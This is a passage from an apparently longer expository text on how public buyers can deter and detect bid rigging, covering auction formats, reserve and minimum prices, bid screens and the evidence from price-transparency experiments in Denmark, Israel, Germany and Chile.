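As the wait grows, this sum approaches v/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.75, even an endless backlog is worth no more than four on-time units, because the oldest needs have lost nearly all their value.

Snyder calls collusion perfect if the sellers can charge the buyer the full value of everything it buys. For that to last, no seller must want to undercut on any backlog, including the most valuable one. Putting k = 1/(1 − θ) into the condition for a large order gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)/(1 − θ), which rearranges to

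**δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − θ).**

If delay destroys all the value, θ is 0 and this is the ordinary condition again. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Value kept per period of delay (θ) | Most valuable backlog, in usual orders | Threshold with two sellers | Threshold with five sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

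Sellers whose δ is between the ordinary threshold and the higher one can still collude, but they have to leave the buyer some of the value. Suppose there are two sellers with no production costs, everyone's δ is 0.55, θ is 0.75, and an on-time unit is worth $100.

If the sellers charge $100, the buyer gains nothing by purchasing and so loses nothing by waiting. After one period it can tender for two units, worth $175 together. The sellers put so little weight on the future that one of them would undercut any joint price above about $122, so the buyer would gain about $53 by waiting.

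To prevent this, the sellers have to lower their everyday price to about $67, where waiting no longer benefits the buyer. The buyer then gains $33 now and $33 next period, which together are worth $51 today. If it waited, it could get two units next period for about $82, for a gain of $93, which is also worth $51 today. So the buyer purchases every period and never builds up a backlog. The threat to wait works as long as the sellers believe the buyer would carry it out if they raised the price.

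For any given θ below 1, sellers that are patient enough can still collude perfectly. But Snyder also shows that, however patient two sellers are, a buyer with low enough costs of delay can hold them to about 79.7 percent of the total value. The same calculation gives roughly 58 percent for three sellers and 37 percent for five. These figures are the most the sellers can get, so a buyer may do better. Against two patient sellers, though, this limit gives the buyer only a modest gain, even with almost no costs of delay.

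The buyer in the model has no other way to resist collusion. It has to take the lowest bid if that bid is worth accepting, and it can't make counteroffers. Snyder adds that if the buyer can choose a higher bid, the losing bids may need to stay secret, since otherwise the sellers might be able to collude perfectly.

### Several buyers

With several buyers, a seller that undercuts on one buyer's backlog risks its profits from all of them. A backlog is therefore less tempting if it comes from a small part of the market. If the largest buyer has a share s of total demand, Snyder's condition for perfect collusion becomes

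δ ≥ (N − 1)/[N − 1 + (1 − θ)/s].

With two sellers and θ at 0.75, the threshold is 0.8 for a buyer that makes up the whole market, 0.67 for one with half of it, and 0.5 for one with a quarter. For a buyer with a tenth of the market, the formula gives 0.29, but sellers that impatient couldn't collude anyway because they would undercut each other on everyone's ordinary orders. The basic condition of 1 − 1/N therefore still applies.

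Waiting gives a buyer leverage only if its share of the market is greater than 1 − θ, the share of value it loses with each period of delay. A hospital group that buys 5 percent of a drug would have to lose less than 5 percent of the value per period. Most buyers probably don't meet this condition.

Snyder's other results follow from the same comparison between one buyer's order and the profits at stake elsewhere. Larger buyers pay no more than smaller ones, and may pay less. If two buyers merge, they get a lower price. The other buyers also pay less, because the sellers have less profit to lose from a price war and can't keep prices as high. But if a buyer grows by adding new business, the other buyers pay more, because the larger market increases the punishment for undercutting. The sellers also gain, since they sell more to the growing buyer at a somewhat lower price.

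A merger here means any arrangement that makes several buyers purchase as one. Without a way to share the gains, such a group tends to break up, because each member would rather have another member wait.

Snyder points out that the theory could be tested by looking at how a merger affects other buyers. If a merged buyer pays less only because it is cheaper to serve or could make the product itself, prices for buyers in unrelated markets should not change. The 1996 paper did not run this test.

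### Should contracts expire together?

Buyers with several contracts to renew can tender them at the same time or spread them out. In 2018 a US judge, Richard Leon, did not think AT&T's purchase of Time Warner would make it easier for the merged company to coordinate with a rival. One reason was that the industry's contracts were long and staggered, so one company would have to "jump first" and hope that the other would follow when its own contracts came up.

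Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues (2020) quote this opinion in *Collusive Market Allocations* but conclude that staggering contracts helps colluders. Suppose that two sellers with equal costs have each reserved one buyer, and that each buyer signs a two-period contract worth $1 million in profit to its supplier. If both contracts come up together, a seller that takes its rival's buyer gains $1 million now, and the rival can't retaliate for two periods. Collusion holds if δ²/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.71. If the contracts come up in alternate periods, the rival can retaliate in the next period. The condition is then δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1, and a δ of 0.62 is enough.

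The effect can be much smaller. In an example by Iossa and colleagues with first-price auctions and sellers whose costs vary at random, synchronizing the contracts raises the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.93. Changing the auction format has a larger effect.

The judge was right about the length of the contracts. Four-period contracts delay punishment, which raises the thresholds in the $1 million example to 0.84 if the contracts are synchronized and 0.79 if they are staggered.

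Iossa and colleagues find that whenever collusion is sustainable, starting it is also profitable. A seller can signal its intention by bidding the reserve price and letting its rival win. The seller gives up only the profit it would have made under competition, and if the rival understands the signal, the seller gets the full benefits of collusion from then on. But Iossa and colleagues assume that the rival will understand, and the judge's doubts were largely about whether a rival would.

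Rivals sometimes reach an understanding quickly. Iossa and colleagues cite a case about US Forest Service timber auctions, in which the colluders were the buyers. A bidding war ended abruptly on June 2, 1967, when a bidder named Vernon Morgan was surprised that nobody bid against him for a small lot. He decided "to experiment". Later that day he stayed out of another sale, and a competitor got the timber for little more than its appraised value. Because the sales were held one after another, Morgan could return the favor within hours.

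### Long contracts can also help sellers

Dana and Fong (2011) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about contract length, since long-term contracts make collusion easier in their model. The results differ because the models assume different customers. Iossa and colleagues have two buyers that hold tenders, while Dana and Fong have a steady stream of consumers who take prices as given and whose contracts naturally end at different times.

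If 60 customers all buy month by month, a seller that cuts its price can win all 60 at once. If they have twelve-month contracts and five expire each month, it can win only five before its rivals respond. The price war that follows costs it about as much in either case. It can't make up for the smaller gain by selling the five customers a year's supply at a good price, because customers who expect a price war won't pay much for the later months. *Intertemporal Bundling and Collusion* (Fishman, 2022) similarly finds that selling products or services for several periods as a package can help sellers collude in a variety of circumstances.

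Patient buyers with such expectations can also help colluders. If buyers respond to a price cut by waiting for the price war they expect, the seller that cut its price makes few sales, so it has less reason to cut the price in the first place. A buyer avoids this problem by holding a tender and committing to award the order.

A long contract helps a buyer most if it puts a lot of business up for competition at once and colluding sellers must wait a long time before they can retaliate against one that undercuts them. A city with several departments buying the same product can arrange this by giving all their contracts the same end date. Thousands of households with separate contracts can't easily do so, and for them longer contracts may just shield the sellers from competition.

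### What waiting and bundling cost

A buyer that waits has to do without the product. In Snyder's examples, a manufacturer without materials misses a peak in demand or loses customers who cancel, and a car rental company that keeps its old cars too long loses business. A city can postpone laying some of its water pipe, but not repairing a burst main. Even if the buyer never carries out its threat to wait, these losses determine how seriously sellers take it.

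Instead of waiting, buyers can stockpile the product or sign contracts for future delivery. Snyder reports similar results for these strategies, under certain assumptions about the costs. But storage costs money, and some goods spoil or become obsolete. A long contract commits the buyer to today's supplier and product, which is a serious drawback if prices are falling or quality is improving quickly.

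Bundling can also drive away bidders. The condition for a large order depends on k(N − 1), so a buyer that doubles an order and thereby loses one of its three bidders gains nothing, since 2 × 1 equals 1 × 2. With five bidders, it would still gain after losing one, but losing two would cancel the gain. A buyer that combines small contracts into one that only the biggest firms can handle may therefore help sellers collude.

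Iossa and colleagues note that some defensive measures are so costly that a buyer does better to tolerate the collusion. They count the inefficiency that defensive measures cause as an often overlooked cost of collusion, which a buyer may bear even if its suppliers never collude.

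## Which auction rules make bid rigging harder?

A buyer that can't delay or combine its orders can still choose the bidding rules, starting with the auction format.

The three suppliers in the earlier example have costs of $17, $19 and $22 a ton. If the two cheapest form a ring in an open auction, they push the price up to about $22, and the $19 supplier has no reason to break the agreement. The $17 supplier is still willing to go down to $17, so the $19 supplier could win only by bidding less than that and losing over $2 a ton. A second-price auction works the same way, because the $17 supplier bids $17 with or without a ring.

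In a first-price auction, the ring gains only if the supplier with a cost of $17 a ton raises its own bid, say to $21.90. Its partner, whose cost is $19, can then bid $21.80 and make $2.80 a ton. The $17 supplier could prevent this by bidding just under $19, but if the suppliers know each other's costs, it would have bid that without the ring, so the ring gains nothing.

The designated winner could instead pay its partner not to undercut it. Collusion raises the winner's profit from about $2 to $4.90 a ton, a gain of $2.90, but the payment would have to be $2.80. Larger rings can't afford such payments. If all three suppliers collude at $25, the winner gains $6 a ton over the competitive price of $19, but the other two could make $6 and $3 by undercutting it, so it would have to pay them $9. A ring facing sealed first-price bids therefore usually depends on the prospect of future contracts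 to stop its members from undercutting the winner.

According to Kovacic and colleagues, Robinson (1985) formalized this argument for rings whose members know each other's valuations, and Marshall and Marx (2006) did so for rings whose members don't.

Open auctions are also easier for a ring to organize. Members only have to avoid bidding against each other. The antique dealers in *United States v. Pook* (1988) did this at public sales, then resold the goods among themselves at a private "knock out" auction and shared the difference in price. With sealed bids, a ring normally has to agree on its bids in advance, and even the losing bids leave a written record. The ring also has to choose its price without seeing outsiders' bids. Suppliers with very low costs may decide they would do better on their own.

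### When the advantage of sealed bids shrinks

The ring in a second-price auction is self-enforcing only if it gives the contract to its lowest-cost member. If it reserved the job for the supplier with costs of $19 a ton, the supplier with costs of $17 could win at $19 and make $2 a ton. Rings that allocate customers in advance run into this problem whenever costs change.

In an example by Iossa and colleagues with randomly varying costs, moving from second-price to first-price auctions makes collusion harder. It raises the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion from 0.87 to 0.93 if the buyers' contracts expire together, and from 0.82 to 0.91 if they are staggered. Sellers that know each other's costs can do better by always letting the lower-cost one win, which allows them to collude in second-price auctions however impatient they are. But first-price auctions can lose their advantage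 if the buyer publishes only the winning price and also sets a very low reserve price.

The vitamins cartel lasted from the 1980s until the late 1990s even though its customers bought through sealed bids. Its members monitored each other's output and corrected any deviations from their agreed market shares at the end of the year. Since each contract was tiny compared with the whole market, a member gained little by cheating to win one.

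### What happened in timber auctions

The US Forest Service adopted more sealed bidding for its timber sales to try to deter collusion. The bidders in these sales are buyers, so a ring tries to keep the price down. Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano (2011), in *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions*, found that sealed auctions attracted more small bidders than open ones and that small bidders won more of the timber. Sealed auctions could also bring in more revenue.

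This supports the advice to use sealed bids, but it doesn't by itself show that they reduce collusion, because a model in which bidders value the timber differently and decide whether to take part can account for the pattern without collusion. A small firm may enter a sealed auction because a large rival can't see its bid and top it. The government can then earn more even if nobody was colluding before.

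Extra bidders help against a ring, especially if they don't belong to it. But a small firm may then win timber that a larger one could have used better. In procurement, the equivalent is a contract that goes to a supplier with higher costs.

### Low and secret reserve prices

In the basic model of collusion, a lower reserve price reduces what the buyer pays without making collusion harder. If suppliers' costs vary, however, a very low reserve price does make collusion harder. It rules out many future sales, so continued collusion is worth less, while a supplier that happens to have a low cost today can still profit from cheating.

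The table uses formulas from Iossa and colleagues for two suppliers and two buyers whose contracts expire together. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100.

| Reserve price | Threshold in first-price auctions | Threshold in second-price auctions | Chance that neither supplier can meet the reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |
| $75 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 6% |
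| $50 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 25% |
| $25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 56% |

Suppose each buyer values the product at $100 and uses second-price auctions. If the two suppliers compete, the best reserve price is $50. If they collude and the buyer can't stop them, the best reserve is about $42, because the buyer then pays the reserve price even when both suppliers could meet it. Cutting the reserve from $50 to $42 raises the chance of buying nothing from 25 to 33 percent.

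Between these cases, the buyer can sometimes prevent collusion altogether. If the suppliers' discount factor is 0.93, a reserve price just below $47 is enough. More patient suppliers require a lower reserve price, and once their discount factor passes about 0.95, the buyer loses more from failed purchases than it saves by preventing collusion.

All this depends on suppliers believing that the buyer will walk away. For buyers that can't make that threat, Kovacic and colleagues suggest a backup contract with a producer of last resort.

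Many governments don't try to set aggressive reserve prices. In the Japanese cities that Chassang and Ortner (2019) studied in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, officials set them by adding up engineers' cost estimates. Ninety-nine percent of the auctions produced a winner, and the cities paid only 7.5 percent less in total than the reserve prices. Such small savings may mean that the estimates were very accurate, but they also suggest that the suppliers were not competing hard.

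Keeping the reserve price secret and varying it at random also makes collusion harder. A supplier that wants to leave a contract to its rival, but take it if the rival's cost is too high, would bid exactly the reserve price. That bid also signals to the rival that the supplier is willing to collude. If the supplier doesn't know the reserve price, it doesn't know what to bid.

However, keeping reserve prices secret may lower the auctioneer's profits. Iossa and colleagues cite an estimate by Li and Perrigne (2003) that it did so in the French forest service's timber sales. Li and Perrigne assumed that bidders competed, so their estimate leaves out any benefit from deterring collusion.

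### Why a minimum price can lower the winning bid

Some governments also set a minimum price for public works and reject every bid below it, because a contractor that bids too low may cut corners or fail to finish. Although this rule prevents low bids, Chassang and Ortner argue that it can undermine a cartel by making it harder to punish members who break the agreement.

Without a minimum price, the other members can punish a member that cheats by bidding so low that it never earns anything again. With an $18 minimum, they can't bid below $18, so a supplier whose cost is $17 can match their bid and make $1 a ton whenever it wins the tie. This makes the threatened price war a weaker punishment, so members are more tempted to cheat, and the cartel has to lower its price to reduce that temptation.

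In Chassang and Ortner's model, cartel members know each other's costs and can make side payments. When the cheapest member wins, the cartel can sustain a price above the minimum if

**the other bidders' combined gains from undercutting ≤ δ × (the cartel's future profits − what its members could earn under the worst punishments).**

Suppose all three suppliers from the earlier example collude at a price of b dollars a ton. The losing suppliers could gain b − 19 and b − 22 by undercutting, for a total of 2b − 41. If the right-hand side is worth $6 per ton of the current order, the cartel can charge up to $23.50. If a minimum price reduces it to $4, the cartel can charge at most $22.50. The price falls by a dollar even though no supplier was going to bid close to the $18 minimum. If the suppliers competed, the price would be $19 with or without the minimum.

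This gives buyers a test for collusion. Under competition, a low minimum price should not reduce the winning bids above it. If suppliers don't know each other's costs, some that would have bid slightly above the minimum may bid exactly the minimum instead, but the bids that remain above it are then higher on average. A fall in the winning bids above the minimum therefore points to a cartel.

Chassang and Ortner applied the test to 10,533 public works auctions held by 14 cities in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture between 2007 and 2016. Six of the cities introduced a minimum price during that time to avoid bids too low for decent work. Chassang and Ortner found no sign that local changes in bidding had prompted the decision.

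Their most detailed evidence comes from Tsuchiura, which introduced minimum prices of 75 to 85 percent of the reserve price in October 2009. Among winning bids above 80 percent of the reserve price, the average fell by 2.6 percentage points relative to two nearby cities. Most of the change came from the cheaper contracts in this group. The fall was 8.4 points at the 20th percentile, 0.6 at the 60th and zero at the 80th. The most expensive contracts therefore stayed about as expensive as before, which the theory allows for.

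Across all six cities, the same group of bids fell by an average of 2.1 points. When Chassang and Ortner included the lower winning bids, the estimated fall was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Their evidence that minimum prices disrupted collusion is therefore stronger than their evidence that the cities saved money. A minimum price excludes some low bids, which can offset what the buyer gains from a weaker cartel.

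Before the rules changed in Tsuchiura, the most active quarter of firms won at prices 3.2 points higher than the others did. Afterward this premium shrank by 2.9 points, while the prices at which occasional bidders won did not fall significantly. This fits a weakening cartel of regular bidders. If prices had fallen because publicity about the new rules attracted more bidders, they should have fallen for all kinds of winners.

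A buyer's safest choice is to set the minimum price at the lowest winning bid it has already seen. In the model, this has no effect on competing suppliers, and if suppliers collude, it can lower the price but not raise it. A higher minimum could make a competitive auction more expensive. It is also safer not to calculate the minimum from the bids received, as some Italian auctions do, because cartel members could agree to bid low during a price war. That would lower the minimum and let the cartel again punish members that break the agreement.

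### More bidders, and less warning of who they are

Each additional ring member at an auction is another bidder who could gain by undercutting the others, so the price the ring can sustain falls. Adding a bidder from outside the ring helps the buyer more, because the ring has to beat that bid.

Inviting more firms may not bring more bids. In Tsuchiura, 330 firms took part in at least one auction, yet the average auction had fewer than four bidders. Chassang and Ortner show how a very large cartel can keep participation low. If a member enters an auction it was meant to stay out of, the others bid low enough to leave it with no profit. Britain's Office of Fair Trading brought a case against 112 construction firms in 2008, and at least 80 admitted to bid rigging. A Dutch construction cartel had about 650 members. Against cartels of this size, inviting more firms helps only if some of them are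 outside the cartel.

The OECD recommends looking for suppliers in other regions and countries, varying the firms invited, and dropping unnecessary demands for turnover or past experience. These steps make it harder for a ring to know which firms it will bid against. But the buyer then knows less about whether a new supplier can do the job.

Hiding bidders' identities makes it harder for a ring to punish cheating, because its members may not know who placed a bid. Kovacic and colleagues suggest using bidder numbers and accepting bids by post or telephone. They would also let a supplier bid under several names, so that a ring member could cheat through a stand-in. Allowing several names might work for antiques but is unlikely to work for airliners. It could also backfire, because one firm could use the names to supply its own cover bids. The OECD wants bidders to disclose their owners to the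 buyer. A buyer can require this and still hide bidders' identities from each other during the tender, although it can rarely hide who won.

When bidders must register in advance and rivals can see the list, ring members can detect cheating before bids are due. They can agree not to register for each other's contracts. If one of them registers anyway, the others can bid competitively in that same auction, so the cheat no longer has a high collusive price to undercut.

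In the example with costs between $0 and $100 and a reserve price of $100, Iossa and colleagues' formulas imply that registration lowers the threshold for collusion in first-price auctions from 0.93 to 0.87. If suppliers have to register before they learn their costs, the threshold falls to 0.71. This effect is larger than that of choosing between first-price and second-price auctions in the same example.

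Buyers still have to check that suppliers are competent. The OECD advises doing this during the tender instead of publishing a list of qualified firms beforehand, though the buyer may then waste time evaluating a bid from an unqualified firm.

A "right of last refusal", which lets the current supplier see the best competing bid and match it, can also make bid rigging easier. If that supplier is the ring's designated winner, it can match a cheating member's bid and take back the contract before the auction ends. Buyers may grant the right to reward good service or avoid the trouble of changing suppliers, but Kovacic and colleagues advise against it unless switching is very costly.

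### Cancelling a tender and certifying a bid

The right to cancel works like a reserve price that the buyer sets after seeing the bids. Atlanta used it to get a slightly lower price for its pipe, but cancelling a tender doesn't stop the same firms from colluding in the next one.

Cancelling also delays the purchase and wastes the money honest firms spent on their bids. The OECD recommends reserving the right to cancel if the outcome isn't competitive, but it also warns against holding another tender just because few firms took part. A second tender may show bidders how little competition they face. An official who dislikes the winner could also abuse the right to cancel.

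A certificate of independent bidding is a signed statement that a bid is genuine and that the firm did not collude. The OECD also wants bidders to disclose any communication with competitors, and it would let the buyer reject a bid submitted without a certificate. The certificate's value is legal and psychological, because the person signing for a colluding firm has to make a specific false statement and can't easily claim later not to have known the rules. It doesn't change what a supplier earns by undercutting the other bidders.

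Certificates cost little, but they target explicit collusion. Tacit colluders could honestly sign that they had never discussed their bids. The OECD combines certificates with warnings about fines and prison, information about leniency for firms that confess, and anonymous channels for reporting suspicions. These measures are more promising against a ring that some employee knows about than against tacit collusion.

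### How well supported is the OECD's advice?

The OECD's 2025 checklist for designing tenders groups dozens of recommendations under six headings, which cover market research, attracting bidders, avoiding predictable contracts, controlling information, choosing award criteria and warning bidders about the law. The checklist cites mainly the OECD's own recommendations and toolkits, so a buyer can't tell from it how strong the evidence is for each item. The table compares the checklist's main advice with the evidence discussed so far, leaving out the advice on lots, which concerns buying from several suppliers.

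| OECD advice | Main support |
| --- | --- |
| Research the market and past prices | Experience; colluding suppliers can also mislead the buyer's research |
| Vary the size and timing of tenders | Theory, with the tetracycline bids as a suggestive case |
| Make it easier for new firms to bid | Theory and data; occasional bidders won at lower prices in Tsuchiura |
| Qualify suppliers during the tender | Theory |
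| Hide bidders' identities from each other | Theory, and experience of how rings police their members |
| Keep the reference price unpublished | Theory; the French timber estimate suggests a cost |
| Consider quality as well as price | Mostly experience |
| Ask bidders to name their subcontractors | Experience of rings that paid losers with subcontracts |
| Reserve the right to cancel | Theory and experience, including Atlanta's |
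| Require certificates and warn of penalties | Legal experience |

The vitamins cartel provides some support for the advice on quality. According to Kovacic and colleagues, its members had reason to worry that a partner would bid the agreed price and then win the contract by offering something better on the side. Buyers can encourage this suspicion by judging bids on more than price. But quality is harder to compare than price, which gives a dishonest official more room to favor a supplier.

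The checklist should recommend sealed first-price bids over open auctions and include minimum prices, but it does neither. The argument for sealed first-price bids is well developed in theory and has some support from timber sales. The Japanese cities provide unusually direct evidence that minimum prices disrupted collusion. Many public buyers already use sealed bids, so leaving them off the checklist may matter little in practice.

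Announcing future projects helps new suppliers prepare but also helps a ring plan who will win them. The OECD recommends announcing projects in general terms, without giving the exact value and date of each tender. That seems sensible, although a ring whose members know the industry well may be able to guess those details.

### What the bids can reveal

A buyer that keeps all bids, including losing ones, can search them for patterns that competing suppliers would be unlikely to produce. Economists call such a test a screen. The simplest screen checks for identical bids, like those for tetracycline. A ring can evade this screen by agreeing on different prices, so more recent screens use patterns that are harder to fake.

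One screen for collusion, by Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), uses tenders with more than one round of bidding. Suppose the first-round bids are $24.00, $24.10 and $24.20 and the buyer asks for new ones. If the firms are competing, the order should often change. The first and second bids are as close together as the second and third, so the two pairs should be about equally likely to swap places. In a ring, the designated winner has to stay lowest, but it doesn't matter which loser comes second. So if the second and third bidders swap much more often than the first and second, Kawai and Nakabayashi treat that as strong evidence of collusion, as Chassang and Ortner explain.

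The evidence can build up quickly. In a hypothetical case where competing firms with bids this close would swap places 40 percent of the time, the lowest bidder has a 60 percent chance of staying ahead of the second in one tender. The chance of this happening in ten independent tenders in a row is 0.6 percent.

Chassang and co-authors (2022) developed another screen based on missing bids. Competing suppliers should sometimes lose by a small margin. If close losing bids are unusually rare, the winners could have bid higher with almost no risk of losing.

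Suppose a firm with a cost of $20 a ton bids $24 and wins 30 percent of its tenders, for an expected profit of $1.20 a ton. If it could bid $24.40 and still win 29.7 percent of them, its expected profit would rise to about $1.31. A firm bidding for itself should raise its bid. One that keeps bidding $24 may be following a plan in which the designated losers bid well above the winner.

Close losing bids can be suspicious too. To remove the temptation to cheat, a ring may tell its designated winner to bid less than the winner would like. Kovacic and colleagues point out that the ring may then need another member to bid almost the same amount, so that the winner can't quietly raise its price. Depending on how a ring works, its bids may be unusually far apart or unusually close together, so a buyer who checks for only one of these patterns can't clear every supplier that doesn't show it.

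Cartels that know about a screen can also change their behavior, for example by placing a few cover bids close to the winning bid or taking turns in a less regular order. Other patterns are more expensive to fake. To pass the rebidding screen, a ring would sometimes have to let the designated winner lose, then compensate it and trust the accidental winner to pay. Even a screen that cartels learn to evade may therefore make collusion less profitable, but a buyer probably does better not to announce exactly what it is looking for.

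The minimum-price test has an advantage here because Tsuchiura's regular bidders could have passed it only by keeping their prices up after the punishment for undercutting had weakened.

### Building the suspicion into the auction

Buyers normally use screens to decide whom to investigate. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, propose using one in the auction itself. They consider a seller with several identical items and bidders who each want one. A machine-learning classifier first labels each bidder as a likely colluder or non-colluder, perhaps using records of earlier auctions.

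The auction then sets a single price using only the bids of bidders not suspected of colluding. These bidders are offered the items first, with buyers chosen at random if there aren't enough items for everyone willing to pay the price. Suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. Since their bids affect neither the price nor the number of items available to them, they can't gain by bidding dishonestly.

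Honest bidders could still try to lower the price by bidding less than an item is worth to them. To prevent this, the auction examines their bids from the lowest upward and stops once it can set a price. A bidder whose bid has been used to set the price cannot win, because the price is never below that bid. So no winner can influence the price it pays. If the classifier makes no mistakes, every bidder does best by bidding truthfully, including the colluders acting together.

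Real classifiers make mistakes. Kudva and colleagues find that labeling an honest bidder as a colluder does more harm than missing a colluder. The mislabeled bidder goes to the back of the queue, and the auction no longer uses its bid to set the price. A classifier should therefore label bidders as colluders only with fairly high confidence. In numerical experiments, the design performed well under collusion compared with standard auctions, even with simple classifiers.

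It would need some adaptation for buying rather than selling. It needs enough honest bidders to set a price, but a tender for a single contract may have none, as St. Louis found. A government would also have to defend treating a firm worse because of a statistical prediction, which may be harder than defending an investigation.

Kudva and colleagues also calculate how many extra honest bidders would offset collusion in a multi-item version of the second-price auction that doesn't use a classifier. If all bidders' valuations come from the same distribution, adding one honest bidder for each colluder ensures that the items create, on average, at least as much value as they would have if the original bidders had not colluded. A buyer may be able to find three more bidders to offset a ring of three, but is unlikely to find 650 new construction firms to offset a ring of 650.

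## Should prices and bids be published?

Screening for rigged bids requires good records, and publishing every bid would let many more people check for rigging. Published prices also let buyers see what others pay and ask for the same price. But colluding suppliers can use these figures to find out who has been undercutting the others.

Stigler thought that collusion usually broke up because of secret price cuts, since sellers that can't see each other's prices have to tell cheating from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares their problem to a gambler's. Losing 20 of 50 rounds of a dice game, when 15 would be normal, may just be bad luck, but a gambler who loses 400 of 1,000 should suspect the die.

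Suppose three colluding sellers each expect to win a third of the orders, but one gives secret discounts and wins half. After 12 orders it will have won about six, but a seller that gave no discounts would win at least six about 18 percent of the time. After 60 orders it will have won about 30, and a seller that gave no discounts would win at least that many less than 1 percent of the time.

The basic condition for collusion assumes that sellers notice every price cut immediately. Suppose instead that cheating raises a seller's profit by a fraction x each period, that its rivals catch it with probability q each period, and that it earns nothing once they do. A seller that never cheats expects 1/(1 − δ) times its normal profit, and a cheater expects (1 + x)/[1 − δ(1 − q)] times. Honesty pays at least as well if

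**δ/(1 − δ) ≥ x/q.**

Publishing prices makes collusion easier because it raises the chance that rivals notice cheating. If cheating raises a seller's profit by half and rivals always notice after one period, collusion requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.33. If rivals have a 5 percent chance of noticing each period, it requires a δ of at least 0.91.

Sellers can also detect more cheating by pooling what they know. In one of Stigler's examples, with ten sellers and 100 customers, a cheater could raise its sales by about 50 percent before rivals working separately became suspicious. If the other nine pooled their information, the limit would be about 29 percent. But a seller that gives secret discounts will also lie to the other sellers. A government that publishes prices taken from real invoices solves this problem for the sellers.

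During a US government survey of steel prices, a firm that bought over 2 percent of the country's sheet steel refused to reveal what it paid, to protect its suppliers. Stigler used the survey as evidence for his theory. Average discounts from list prices ranged from 0.9 to 8.8 percent across eight steel products and were generally larger where prices varied more between buyers. He considered this fairly favorable to the theory but not strong support.

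### The Danish concrete experiment

In October 1993 Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to publish the prices individual suppliers charged for ready-mixed concrete. A 1990 law required it to promote competition through "the largest possible transparency". Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) describe the results in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

Concrete keeps for only about two hours in a mixer truck, so plants rarely deliver more than about twenty miles away, and usually fewer than five plants can serve a given building site. The two largest firms, Unicon and 4K, had almost identical public list prices in each region. Firms competed instead through confidential discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 percent.

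The Council collected invoices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants around Copenhagen, around Aarhus and in Northern Jutland. For each plant it published the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices, usually after a delay of about three months. It hoped builders would use the figures to bargain. The first set, for January 1994, came out on April 8.

By October, average prices for the two grades had risen 19 percent, while consumer prices rose about 2 percent. Around Aarhus, where four plants had nearly the whole market, prices jumped by 20 to 25 percent between April and July and then leveled off. Prices there had varied by as much as 30 percent around the average before the jump, but by the end of the data they varied by only 2 to 4 percent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

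Higher demand or costs could have raised prices without collusion, but they probably do not explain this increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994 as construction recovered, but it was still below its 1991 level. The plants probably had spare capacity, since in 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994, they used only about 41 percent of their production capacity and 62 percent of their delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

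Albaek and colleagues had no unpublished regions to compare with and no prices from before January 1994. The Council had some earlier data but refused to share it. It is therefore possible that a price war during the recession had pushed prices unusually low and that they would have recovered anyway.

Two details make that less likely. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the Council published figures for only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants may have had no close competitor to watch. The price increases for the two published grades also did not match the change in the average price of all Danish concrete. The case is persuasive for a study without a control group, but the 19 percent is a poor estimate of how much publication alone raised prices.

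The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that found higher American rail freight rates after Congress made railroads disclose individual contract terms.

### Experiments that disagree

The result was the opposite in Israel, where large supermarket chains had to post the price of every item online from May 2015. Before the rule took effect, Ater and Rigbi hired a survey firm to collect prices in stores. *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2019) compares the later price changes with those in four control groups: the chains' own online shops, products whose prices a consumer council already published, drugstores, and small grocery stores. Supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to these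 groups.

Few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites, but journalists could now compare supermarkets easily, and discount chains cited the journalists' surveys in advertisements. Prices also became more uniform, as they had in Denmark, so similar prices alone are not a sign of collusion.

Germany has required gas stations to report every price change in real time since 2013, and smartphone apps pass the prices on to drivers. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German stations with French ones and found that gasoline prices fell by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by 1.8 percent. The oil companies learned little from the new system because they already had their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day.

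Diesel drivers gained less than gasoline drivers, which may be because they travel about twice as far each year and were already paying more attention to prices. The effects shrank after five months, but local radio reports about cheap stations strengthened them.

The German result depends somewhat on the comparison. An earlier study of a panel of European countries found that prices rose, but Montag and colleagues still found a fall when they used the other EU countries as controls. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) also found a fall in Germany, of two to three cents per litre, but no notable change from similar rules in France and an eventual price increase in Austria.

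In Chile, gas stations had to update their prices on a public website within 15 minutes of changing them at the pump. The government introduced the site region by region between March and July 2012. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) uses this gradual introduction to compare margins before and after stations joined the site, with stations elsewhere as the comparison group. Margins rose by 9 percent on average. They rose by about 12 percent in the poorest areas but fell by 4 percent in the richest, where drivers searched for prices more.

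Data from a smartphone app showed the same pattern. Margins were higher where there was some searching than where there was almost none or a lot. This is only a correlation, and some of the people searching may have been station managers checking on rivals.

Luco also cites a study by Rossi and Chintagunta of price signs on Italian highways, which found that margins fell by 20 percent on average. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes one such sign, which was hard to miss and showed the prices at the next four stations. Drivers had previously known none of these prices.

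Early results may not last. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to tell the authorities their next day's prices. According to research that Luco cites, the stations took twelve years to learn how to run an effective cartel through this system.

### When only sellers see the prices

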